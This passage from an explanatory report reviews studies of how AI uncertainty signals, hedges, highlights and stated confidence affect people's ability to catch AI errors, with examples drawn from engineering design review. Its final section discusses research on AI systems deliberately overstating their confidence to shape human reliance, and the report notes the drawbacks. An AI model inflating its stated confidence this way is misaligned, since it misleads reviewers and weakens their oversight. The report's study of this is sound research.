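| Description and targeted hedges | 13 | 21 |
| Description and self-hedges | 10 | 32 |

Reviewers catch about four more errors and make four more needless challenges when the AI uses targeted hedges, whereas with self-hedges they catch about one more error and make 15 more needless challenges. Reviewers would probably challenge fewer outputs if they knew the AI was usually right, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge would still matter.

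### Why the model's uncertainty missed its errors

Poelitz and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on two kinds of difficulty. Making the instructions vaguer led to more errors and raised the models' entropy by about 0.3 to 0.5 at each step. Adding pieces that resembled the right one lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 points at each step but raised entropy by only 0.05 to 0.19.

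The models often moved most of their probability to one of the similar pieces, and the similar pieces didn't make them spread it more widely. A model that gives 90% to the wrong spiral has the same entropy as one that gives 90% to the right spiral, so the calculation can't distinguish them.

Engineers could run into both kinds of difficulty. A vague request such as "size the beam" might make an AI tool visibly uncertain. But if a project folder holds wind data for two sites with similar names, the tool might pick the wrong file with high confidence, so a hedge based on entropy would not appear.

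On instructions from the original game, entropy only weakly predicted the three models' errors (AUROC 0.55–0.66). Hedging the more uncertain half of placements would have covered 57–68% of the wrong ones and 41–48% of the correct ones.

An AI could also ask a question instead of hedging. GPT-5 asked for clarification on about 17% of instructions when it saw the pieces as images, and nearly all its questions named the confusing piece. It asked twice as often on turns where the AI in the recording had picked the wrong piece (22% versus 11%). This is promising because a person can learn from a question what information is missing. But the pattern disappeared when GPT-5 read descriptions of the pieces instead of seeing them, and the other two models asked too rarely to show a pattern.

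### Judging a recording

The participants' decisions had no effect on the game, and those who chose to ask for an explanation never received one. The experiment therefore measured whether people suspected an error, not whether they would have fixed it. In a live project, a reviewer might resolve a doubtful output with one follow-up question, so a needless challenge would take little time. But she might challenge fewer outputs if each query delayed her own work.

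The AI also had a higher error rate than most design tools. Nearly two thirds of its outputs were wrong, so even a badly targeted hedge usually marked an error. At a lower error rate, the same hedging rule would mostly flag correct work.

People's impressions of the interaction were a poor guide to how well they caught errors. On a five-point scale, they rated its smoothness 4.1 with the original message, 3.3 with targeted hedges and 3.0 with the board. A company that chose the interface its reviewers found smoothest could therefore end up with the one where they catch the fewest errors.

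### Correcting boundaries that an AI has drawn

A study of image labelling gives better evidence that an AI's own uncertainty can help. Developers of driving systems need photographs with a tight box around each car, pedestrian and cyclist. An AI usually draws the boxes and reviewers correct them. The AI can correctly label a car and still misplace the edge of its box, so its confidence in the label doesn't help reviewers find bad edges.

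In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people recruited online each corrected an AI's boxes in 15 driving photographs. Half saw ordinary boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders coloured from blue for low uncertainty about the box's position to red for high uncertainty. The AI estimated the uncertainty of each edge, and the researchers calibrated these estimates, scaled them to the size of the box and averaged them to get one colour per box. The researchers told people to pay particular attention to uncertain boxes but still check the others.

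The researchers scored each box by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. If a drawn box is the right size, 100 pixels wide, but sits 5 pixels too far to the left, the two boxes share 95 pixels of width and together cover 105, so the score is about 90%. Three of the researchers redrew the correct boxes because the original ones contained many mistakes.

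| | AI alone | People without colours | People with colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average box score | 86.9% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Average time per image | – | 26.7 seconds | 24.8 seconds |

People who saw the colours improved the AI's boxes by about 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 points without them, and took 7% less time. The difference in final quality is small, like being 5.8 pixels off instead of 6.2 on a box 100 pixels wide.

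The improvement in quality was statistically significant, but the time saving was significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes that the colours couldn't slow people down. Once the researchers allowed for how good the AI's original boxes were, the improvement in quality was smaller and no longer significant overall. It remained significant on the two thirds of images where the AI was least certain, which is where the colours ought to help most.

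The pattern of edits shows how the colours probably worked. Without them, people were less likely to change a box the more uncertain the AI was about it, so they spent much of their effort on boxes that were already good. With colours, they were more likely to change the uncertain boxes. (They also changed fewer of the certain ones, which is a risk if the AI is wrong about those.)

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues didn't count how many bad boxes people found or how many good ones they needlessly changed, so their results don't give a catch rate or a false rejection rate. The higher average score means helpful changes outweighed harmful ones, but people could have reached that score by slightly improving many boxes while missing a few that were badly wrong.

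### How much is this like checking a drawing?

A reviewer checking an AI-generated drawing also has many small positions to inspect and limited time. For example, a steel connection might have 40 bolt holes, all with the right label and diameter, but one of them 6 mm out of place. That hole would look normal. If the AI could mark the least certain positions, the reviewer could check those first, as the people in the image study did.

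Someone checking a red box can see in the photograph where the car ends and move the edge, but a drawing of a connection doesn't show where a hole ought to be. The reviewer has to work that out from the matching beam, the bolt spacing rules and the design forces. A coloured mark might lead her to the right hole, but she may still be unable to tell that its position is wrong.

The kind of uncertainty also differs. The AI in the image study was often uncertain because another object hid part of a car, and people are good at guessing the shape of the hidden part. An AI drawing tool might be uncertain for reasons the reviewer can't resolve by looking, such as a lack of similar connections in its training data.

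Average positional accuracy is also the wrong measure for a drawing. An improvement of half a pixel on every box is useful for training a driving system, but a connection with one misplaced hole among 40 may not fit together. The study is reasonable evidence that colour can direct a reviewer's attention within a crowded image, but much weaker evidence that it would help her find a rare, serious error in a drawing.

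### Highlighting code

Software can also highlight the most uncertain parts of an AI's text. One simple method is to mark every token to which the model assigned a low probability. But a token can have a low probability because other wordings would work equally well, not because it is wrong. If an AI names a task "Erect steel frame", it might assign "Erect" a probability of only 30% because "Install" and "Assemble" would also fit, while assigning 95% to a wrong date next to it.

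*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting improbable tokens with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would be most likely to change. Thirty programmers worked with code written by OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. The code had either no highlights or one of these two kinds.

To find the likely edits, the researchers had already asked other programmers to correct the same code, six per task. If three of the six changed a token, its edit probability was 50%. In one example, the code contained a 1 that should have been −1. Highlighting likely edits marked this number, while highlighting improbable tokens marked the function's name, which could have been different but wasn't necessarily wrong.

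Programmers finished faster, made more targeted changes and rated the highlights as more useful when the highlights marked code they were likely to edit. Highlighting improbable tokens had no benefit over showing no highlights.

This is good evidence that the choice of what to highlight matters, but the comparison gave the likely-edit highlights an advantage. Six people had already corrected the same code that the participants were checking, so the highlights were close to an answer key, like the targeted hedges in the puzzle experiment. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of how programmers change AI-written code. A design firm could use its review records in the same way, although they would contain only the errors that reviewers had noticed.

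The researchers also chose only code that contained errors, so a programmer who distrusted all of it would have been right every time. An engineer who did the same when reviewing mostly correct work would waste a lot of effort.

When asked about possible designs, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They wanted highlights narrow enough to help locate an error, and explanations of why the AI was uncertain.

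### Highlighting answers to reasoning questions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlights on ordinary text. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to count the beans in two photographs of jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

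One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with improbable tokens highlighted, in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between 37% and 61%. A third group saw a fixed sentence reminding them to verify the information, and a fourth had to work out the AI's answer from hints. The researchers counted only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

On the LSAT questions, people rejected 62% of the wrong advice with highlights and 44% without them, a statistically significant difference. But they also rejected more of the right advice, 48% compared with 34%. That increase was nearly as large, though not statistically significant, and d′ rose only from 0.26 to 0.36. The highlights mostly made people more reluctant to change their answers.

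In the bean-jar task, the researchers could measure how far people moved towards the AI's advice. If moving more than halfway counts as accepting it, highlights had almost no effect on acceptance of good or bad advice. If only complete adoption counts, people with highlights accepted significantly less good advice (30%, against 47% without highlights). They seem to have hesitated to adopt the AI's advice fully, whether or not it was right.

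People who saw the highlights also spent longer on the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. Bo and colleagues suggest that the added information may have been too confusing. People knew that red meant uncertain, but not that the colours came from the probabilities of individual tokens.

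The fixed reminder seemed to work better on the LSAT questions. People who saw it rejected more wrong advice (56% against 44%) and slightly less right advice (29% against 34%). The sentence was the same on every answer, so people couldn't have used it to tell which advice was wrong. It might have prompted them to check the reasoning, but they spent hardly any longer on the advice than the control group. The LSAT result could easily be chance, because Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, and the reminder didn't significantly improve discrimination on the bean jars.

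### Probabilities beside each possible answer

An AI can also show a probability for each complete answer, which is easier to interpret than the probability of a single word. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Everyone saw an AI's ranked list of six possible names. About half also saw the probability of each name, with a bar coloured from green to red.

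People who saw the probabilities chose the right name 57% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw only the ranking. The increase was significant, but it doesn't show that people became better at finding errors. The AI's first suggestion was right for 59% of the photographs, so someone who always accepted it would have beaten both groups. The probabilities may have helped people notice weak suggestions, or they may have led people to choose the AI's first suggestion more often.

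### Explaining the uncertainty or the answer

A reviewer can learn from a percentage how uncertain an AI is, but not what to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations in a fact-checking task with 208 people. An AI judged each of eight claims true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. People could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

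One group also read an explanation of the verdict, which referred to the evidence for it. Another read an explanation of the uncertainty, which showed where passages agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty. A control group saw only the verdict and percentage restated in words. In a schedule, a verdict explanation might be that the AI chose 14 March because fabrication takes 20 days. An uncertainty explanation might be that the supplier's email gives 20 days but the contract gives 30.

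People named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. They found both kinds of explanation helpful, especially when the AI was right or very confident. People tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the documents if they trusted it less.

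This is a sensible way for people to divide their attention if they can recognise a flawed explanation. A wrong explanation that reads well is dangerous because it gives them no reason to open the documents. The hospital staff described earlier also spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule when the AI gave reasons for its advice.

Easy access to the documents probably made a difference. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people opened linked sources only 22–28% of the time, whereas in their own experiment the documents were one click away in the same window. In early trials, people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit. The final experiment therefore shows how people use evidence to judge an AI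 quickly, which is closer to a busy design review than to an independent check.

### Better discrimination or just more rejection?

The table below shows how each signal changed the catch rate and the false rejection rate. In each pair, the first figure is for people or answers without the signal, and the second is for those with it. Blank cells are not zeros.

| Study and task | Signal | Where it appeared | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
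|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poelitz and colleagues, puzzle | Precise description | Every placement | 22% → 43% | 21% → 21% | 0.02 → 0.61 |
| Same | Hedge added to description | About half of wrong placements | 43% → 64% | 21% → 26% | 0.61 → 0.98 |
| Same | Hedge added to description | Where the model was uncertain | 43% → 50% | 21% → 40% | 0.61 → 0.25 |
| Kim and colleagues, medical questions | First-person hedge | Random answers | 44% → 52% | 8% → 11% | 1.26 → 1.29 |
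| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | Highlights | Improbable tokens | 44% → 62% | 34% → 48% | 0.26 → 0.36 |
| Same | Fixed reminder | Every answer | 44% → 56% | 34% → 29% | 0.26 → 0.70 |
| Same, bean jars | Highlights | Improbable tokens | 39% → 42% | 20% → 20% | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, image boundaries | Coloured borders | Every box, by uncertainty | | | |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, code | Highlights | Likely edits | | | |
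| Same | Highlights | Improbable tokens | | | |
| Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues, image naming | Probabilities | Every possible name | | | |
| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | Explanation of uncertainty | Every verdict | | | |

The catch rates aren't comparable between studies, because the tasks and error rates differ, so the comparison within each row is more informative. In the bean jar task, people counted as rejecting the advice if they moved their estimate no more than halfway towards it.

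Precise descriptions and targeted hedges in the puzzle experiment most clearly helped people tell errors from correct outputs. With both, people caught many more errors and rejected few or no additional correct outputs. The random medical hedges and the LSAT highlights mainly made people reject more outputs overall. The catch rate alone doesn't show this difference, because the LSAT highlights and the targeted hedges both raised it by about 20 points. The self-hedges in the puzzle also made people reject more, but mostly correct placements.

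The image and code studies don't separate the two effects in this way, but they found that people worked better or faster. General caution alone doesn't easily explain this, since it would have slowed people down.

Much of the strongest evidence comes from signals that a working tool couldn't produce. Placing the targeted hedges required knowing the right answers, and the highlights on likely edits relied on corrections people had already made to the same code. The coloured borders in the image study are the main exception. They came from the AI's own estimates and still led to slightly better boxes. But the researchers had calibrated those estimates for this kind of photograph, and the reviewers could see for themselves where each object ended. A design tool may lack both advantages.

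## What happens to errors that carry no warning?

When an AI flags some of its outputs, reviewers may check the others less carefully and miss errors they would otherwise have caught. In that case, flags raise the overall catch rate only if they mark a large enough share of the errors. Some errors, such as a missing step in a plan, are almost impossible to flag because the plan contains nothing to mark.

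### Why an unflagged output can look safe

Reviewers have limited time, so extra minutes on flagged outputs usually leave fewer for the rest. They may also take the lack of a flag as a sign that an output is correct. Researchers who study false news call this the implied truth effect. In the first experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect*, with 5,271 people, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines but made false headlines without a warning seem more accurate.

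Reviewers can reasonably check unflagged outputs somewhat less closely. Suppose 100 outputs contain 20 errors, and the AI flags 12 of the errors and 8 correct outputs. The 80 unflagged outputs contain 8 errors, so each has a 10% chance of being wrong instead of 20%. But if the AI flags only 4 of the errors and the same 8 correct outputs, 16 of the 88 unflagged outputs are wrong, or about 18%. A reviewer who doesn't know how many errors the flags miss may relax just as much in this case.

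### How many errors must the flags cover?

Suppose reviewers catch a share a of flagged errors, b of unflagged errors, and c of all errors when there are no flags. If the AI flags a share f of its errors, reviewers catch fa + (1 − f)b of them. As long as a is larger than b, this is an improvement on c when:

f > (c − b) / (a − b)

With the invented values a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The table applies these values to 20 errors.

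| Share of errors flagged | Flagged errors caught | Unflagged errors caught | Total caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags in use | – | – | 10 |
| 20% | 3.2 of 4 | 4.8 of 16 | 8 |
| 40% | 6.4 of 8 | 3.6 of 12 | 10 |
| 60% | 9.6 of 12 | 2.4 of 8 | 12 |

A catch rate of 50% without flags is fairly realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs.

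The share of errors that flags must cover before they help depends heavily on how much reviewers relax. If reviewers still caught 45% of unflagged errors, flags would help once they covered 14% of errors. If reviewers caught only 10%, flags would have to cover 57%.

The condition depends on the share of errors the AI flags, however accurate its flags are. If 20 of 100 outputs contain errors and the AI correctly flags only one of them, with no false flags, its flags are perfectly accurate but cover only 5% of the errors. With the same invented rates, reviewers would catch six or seven errors instead of 10. False flags don't appear in the formula, but they take up reviewers' time.

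Flags can miss many errors. *PremiseCheck* (2026) simulated flagging factual errors in reviews of scientific papers, where 4.8% of comments contained one. A reader who checked only the three most suspicious comments on each paper would have found an error for 40% of the papers whose reviews contained any. For the other 60%, the reader would have skipped every comment with an error.

Flags can also do harm even when they raise the total number of errors caught. When they cover 60% of errors in the example, reviewers catch 3.6 more of the flagged errors but 1.6 fewer of the unflagged ones. If an unflagged error does more than 2.25 times as much damage on average as a flagged one, the loss outweighs the gain. This could easily happen in engineering, because a wrong wind load can affect the whole structure without widening a surrogate's range.

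### Do reviewers really catch fewer unflagged errors?

The evidence from AI studies is mixed. In the image-labelling study, people who saw coloured borders changed fewer of the boxes the AI was certain about. But in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers rejected more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge. General hedges made almost no difference to how often people rejected those answers. The averages from the puzzle experiment also suggest targeted hedges made people accept fewer of the unhedged errors.

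If people catch at least as many unflagged errors as before, flags that make them more suspicious help no matter what share of errors they cover. The difference may arise because a fact-checker's warning implies that someone has checked the headlines, whereas "I'm not sure" reminds people that the AI can be wrong. None of these experiments tested that explanation. A design firm could measure the effect on its own reviewers by planting known errors among unflagged outputs, with flags on for some batches and off for others.

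### Uncertainty for words, steps and whole answers

Uncertainty marks inside a single answer might also make its unmarked parts look safe. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same answers and could open the AI's links or search the web.

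The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions:

- The plain version showed no uncertainty.
- The whole-answer version had a bar with one uncertainty score.
- The step version had a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- The word version shaded words red according to how improbable the model had found them.

| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Final answers right |
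|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 17% | 0.90 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 45% | 23% | 0.60 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 48% | 18% | 0.87 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 43% | 11% | 1.02 | 64.8% |

(The d′ values are again rough.)

Word shading significantly raised agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. The four groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how much the AI's correctness affected agreement, so the differences in d′ could easily be chance.

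Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading reassured people. This is plausible because most words in a fluent answer are probable and would have had little shading. A wrong claim in unshaded words would then have looked certain.

The step diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it opened fewer links and made fewer web searches. Twelve people in this group verified no answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. Some people who hadn't checked said the AI had already summarised the key information. The published click rates are inconsistent with one another, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

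People with the step diagram were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty (3.96 against 4.25 on a five-point scale), yet they seem to have done less to resolve their doubts. They did search more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The study can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of how each version measured and displayed uncertainty. The whole-answer and step scores came from asking the model, while the shading came from word probabilities. The researchers deliberately used the kind of scores current models provide, which are often overconfident, so better scores might have had different effects.

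### When the AI's confidence rubs off

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and gave a confidence level every time. In the middle stage, the AI was right in 80% of cases and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Without its help, people were right only about 64% of the time.

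When people began working with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's confidence. Some of this shift remained after they stopped working with it. The shift was smaller when people were told immediately whether their answers were right.

In the middle stage, people recorded each answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's answer. This didn't protect them from the AI's influence, which must have carried over from earlier cases.

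People's accuracy did not change when their confidence did. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and among them, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's were worse calibrated. More accurate people had tended to be slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation was no longer significant in the later stages.

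If reviewers respond in the same way, a design tool that usually reports high confidence could make them surer of their own judgment without improving it. They wouldn't necessarily accept more errors. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with poorer calibration followed fewer of its predictions, both wrong and right, and made less accurate final decisions.

Everyone in the experiment saw an AI with the same average confidence, so it's unknown whether a less confident AI would have made people more doubtful. No group worked without the AI throughout, so some of the change might have come from practice.

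### Steps that the AI left out

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested whether people notice omissions. They asked people to plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. The researchers had removed a key step from GPT-4's advice for each event.

In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they chose to see it for 81% of the events. People included the missing step in 30% of the plans they made without advice but only 15% of those they made with it. However, people who declined advice may have been better planners to begin with.

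The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 300 people to work with or without advice on two of the events. The researchers removed two more points from the advice, so it lacked three steps in total. People without advice included 24.7% of the missing steps in their plans, and people with advice included 17.9%. The advice therefore reduced the number included by about a quarter, even though the instructions warned that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information.

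Many people stayed close to the AI's advice. In the first study, 53% of the plans made with advice were more than 80% similar to it by the researchers' measure. In the second study, receiving advice also increased people's confidence in themselves and in the AI.

The participants were writing plans, not reviewing them for gaps, so a reviewer clearly told to look for omissions might do better. GPT-4 scored the plans and may have made mistakes. But *EduPanel* also suggests that omissions are harder to notice. Its experts caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives, in which the AI had failed to report something.

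Removing the AI wouldn't solve the problem. In the second study, plans made with advice contained 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans made without it. Planners need a way to keep the AI's contributions while still noticing what it left out.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A planner could list the necessary steps before opening the AI's schedule, and an engineer could estimate a frame's sway before looking at the prediction. A listed step missing from the schedule would then stand out, even if the AI had flagged nothing.

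In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, a study of chest X-rays, doctors first looked for abnormalities alone and then looked again with the software's help. Alone, non-experts found 66% of the abnormalities and experts found 78%. The software missed 13 abnormalities, but at least one doctor found 12 of these. The doctors also accepted the software's detection of 78 of 117 abnormalities that they had missed at first.

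These results suggest that people and software can each catch what the other misses, but they don't measure the benefit of judging first. That would require a comparison with doctors who saw the software's findings from the start. Requiring only one of several readers to find something is also a low standard, since most offices have only one or two people checking a design.

The main drawback is the time the reviewer spends redoing part of the AI's job. Her own answer must also be good enough to compare usefully with the AI's, and most students in the truss experiment chose badly when they worked alone. A quicker version would cover only what uncertainty ranges leave out. Writing down the site's wind load, the type of column base and the required inspections might take a few minutes, while designing the frame again could take days.

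### Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs

A random sample can reveal errors that no flag marks. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) describes how the United States uses one to check SNAP, its food assistance programme. Each month, state officials draw a random sample of households. Auditors re-examine the case files, interview people again and collect new information. They can therefore find unreported income from a job, which an AI reading the original documents could not detect.

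Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs is better for measuring errors than for catching them. If 8 of 80 unflagged outputs are wrong, a sample of 10 will contain only one error on average. But if reviewers find every error in the sample, they can estimate what share of all errors the flags catch. Suppose they find 12 errors among the flagged outputs and 2 in a random sample of 20 of the 80 unflagged ones. They can then estimate that the 80 contain about 8 errors, so the flags caught about 12 of 20 errors, or 60%.

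This estimate would be very uncertain, since the 80 outputs could plausibly contain from 2 to about 20 errors. A firm would need to combine samples from many batches. Even if 30 random checks found no errors, the firm could only rule out error rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence. The checks also take a lot of work, because the auditor can't rely on the same documents and assumptions as the AI.

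A sample also gives reviewers a realistic estimate of the error rate, which could affect how carefully they work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that checked financial summaries and could look up the original figures. An error appeared in 30% of the summaries. When the model's instructions gave the error rate as 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per summary. This matters for firms that use one AI to check another, but it isn't evidence about people.

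People respond to the errors they see, though perhaps only modestly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI's results on ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. People could then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI and did not test how carefully people checked its work.

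Reviewers who mainly want to catch errors can check the riskiest unflagged cases instead of random ones. Chohlas-Wood simulated a version of this approach for SNAP in which staff checked all the AI's flags before payment, then checked unflagged cases in order of predicted risk. Under the main assumptions, this combination cost about one-seventh as much as selecting cases by risk alone.

That result depends on assumed performance figures, including that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents. The simulation also assumes that a check of an unflagged case is as likely to succeed as it would be without flags, which leaves out the implied truth effect. The saving could be smaller if real reviewers checked unflagged cases less carefully. In flagged cases, the simulation assumes that staff check only the flagged problem.

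### Rerunning uncertain predictions

Engineers can run the full simulation whenever a surrogate's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, as Luxton and colleagues suggested for Arup's steel frames. This check reveals any difference between the surrogate and the simulation, so it catches every bad prediction whose uncertainty is above the threshold.

If engineers then check nothing else, a = 1 and b = 0, and the condition for flags to help becomes f > c. If ordinary review would catch half of the bad predictions, reruns alone would do better only when more than half of them were above the threshold. Engineers can estimate that share on held-out designs before adopting the rule. In the crash study described earlier, the two designs with the worst predictions had ranges no wider than the others, so a threshold on width could have missed both.

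A lower threshold covers more bad predictions but takes more computing time. If a full simulation took an hour, rerunning 30 of 100 designs would take 30 hours. Engineers could save some of that time by considering the design limit as well as the width of the predicted range. With a sway limit of 50 mm, a wide range of 10 to 34 mm is harmless, but a narrow range of 46 to 51 mm is a good reason for a rerun because it crosses the limit.

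The evidence for this rule comes from tests of surrogate accuracy, not from trials with engineers. The rule also can't catch a wrong input, such as another site's wind load, because the full simulation would use the same value.

### Weighing the cost of a check against the loss

A wide range or a low confidence score doesn't by itself justify a check, because some errors matter much more than others. A reviewer can compare the expected benefit of a check with its cost and check when:

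probability of error × avoidable loss > cost of the check

The avoidable loss is the harm that finding the error now would prevent. Suppose a connection has a 5% chance of being wrong, and correcting it after fabrication would cost $40,000 more than correcting it now. A check that was certain to find the error would save an expected $2,000, so it would be worthwhile at a cost of $600. If the check would find only half of such errors, the expected saving falls to $1,000, which is still more than the check costs. A perfect check would break even if the chance of error were 1.5%.

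In a schedule, the avoidable loss can be small even when the uncertainty is large. The foundations in the earlier example could run five days late without delaying the project, so a three-day error there might do no harm. A three-day error in steel fabrication would delay the finish by three days.

The rule also applies to unflagged outputs, which can still be wrong. If 10% of them contain errors, a $600 check is worthwhile whenever the avoidable loss exceeds $6,000. Shared inputs are especially worth checking. One check of the wind load covers every frame on the site, so even a small chance of error can justify it.

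The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on accurate probabilities and losses. If a poorly calibrated model gives the connection a 1% chance of being wrong when the real chance is 5%, the expected saving appears to be $400 and the reviewer skips a check she should make. The losses are also hard to estimate, particularly for injuries, and estimating them for hundreds of minor outputs could cost more than checking the outputs.

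### Should an AI overstate its confidence?

Some researchers have argued that calibrated confidence isn't always best, because people don't use it well. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people often gave too little weight to advice that was better than their own judgment. In one task, people identified a painting's period correctly 64% of the time, while the advice was right 90% of the time.

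The researchers trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice, then used it to find the most helpful way of changing the stated confidence. For an AI with true confidence p in its answer, the adjustment is:

stated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αx + β)), where x = ln(p / (1 − p))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the AI's stated confidence stays the same. Raising β to 1 doesn't change the AI's answer, but it turns 60% confidence into 80% and 90% into 96%, and the stated confidence never falls below 73%.

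The researchers tested adjusted confidence on four tasks, with 50 people per task, and final accuracy improved on nearly all of them. When they repeated two of the tasks with British participants, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with adjusted confidence than with unadjusted confidence. The improvement was significant when they combined the American and British results. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, but it was roughly calibrated before the adjustment.

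This exaggeration can mislead people, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge. They say their methods aren't suitable for practical use and present the work as a reason to study how people respond to AI. They didn't test experts or measure how people adapt over time. Players in the capitals game kept making worse decisions long after an AI had been confidently wrong, so exaggeration might eventually reduce trust in good advice.

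For error detection, there is a further problem, because final accuracy can improve while people catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and people follow 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. They end up with 66 correct answers. If exaggerated confidence raises these rates to 85% and 65%, they get 75 correct, but they catch only 7 of the AI's errors instead of 10. (These rates are invented.)

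That could be a very bad trade in structural design, where a missed error can do far more harm than a needless query, although it would be a good one if all mistakes were equally serious. The adjustment also removes low scores that a reviewer would otherwise have used to decide where to look, so some errors that would have been flagged no longer are.

Vodrahalli and colleagues note that developers could use the same method but choose a different adjustment for tasks where mistakes are very serious. For a structural design tool, the best adjustment might be to understate its confidence, but reviewers would then make more needless checks and might learn to ignore the warnings.
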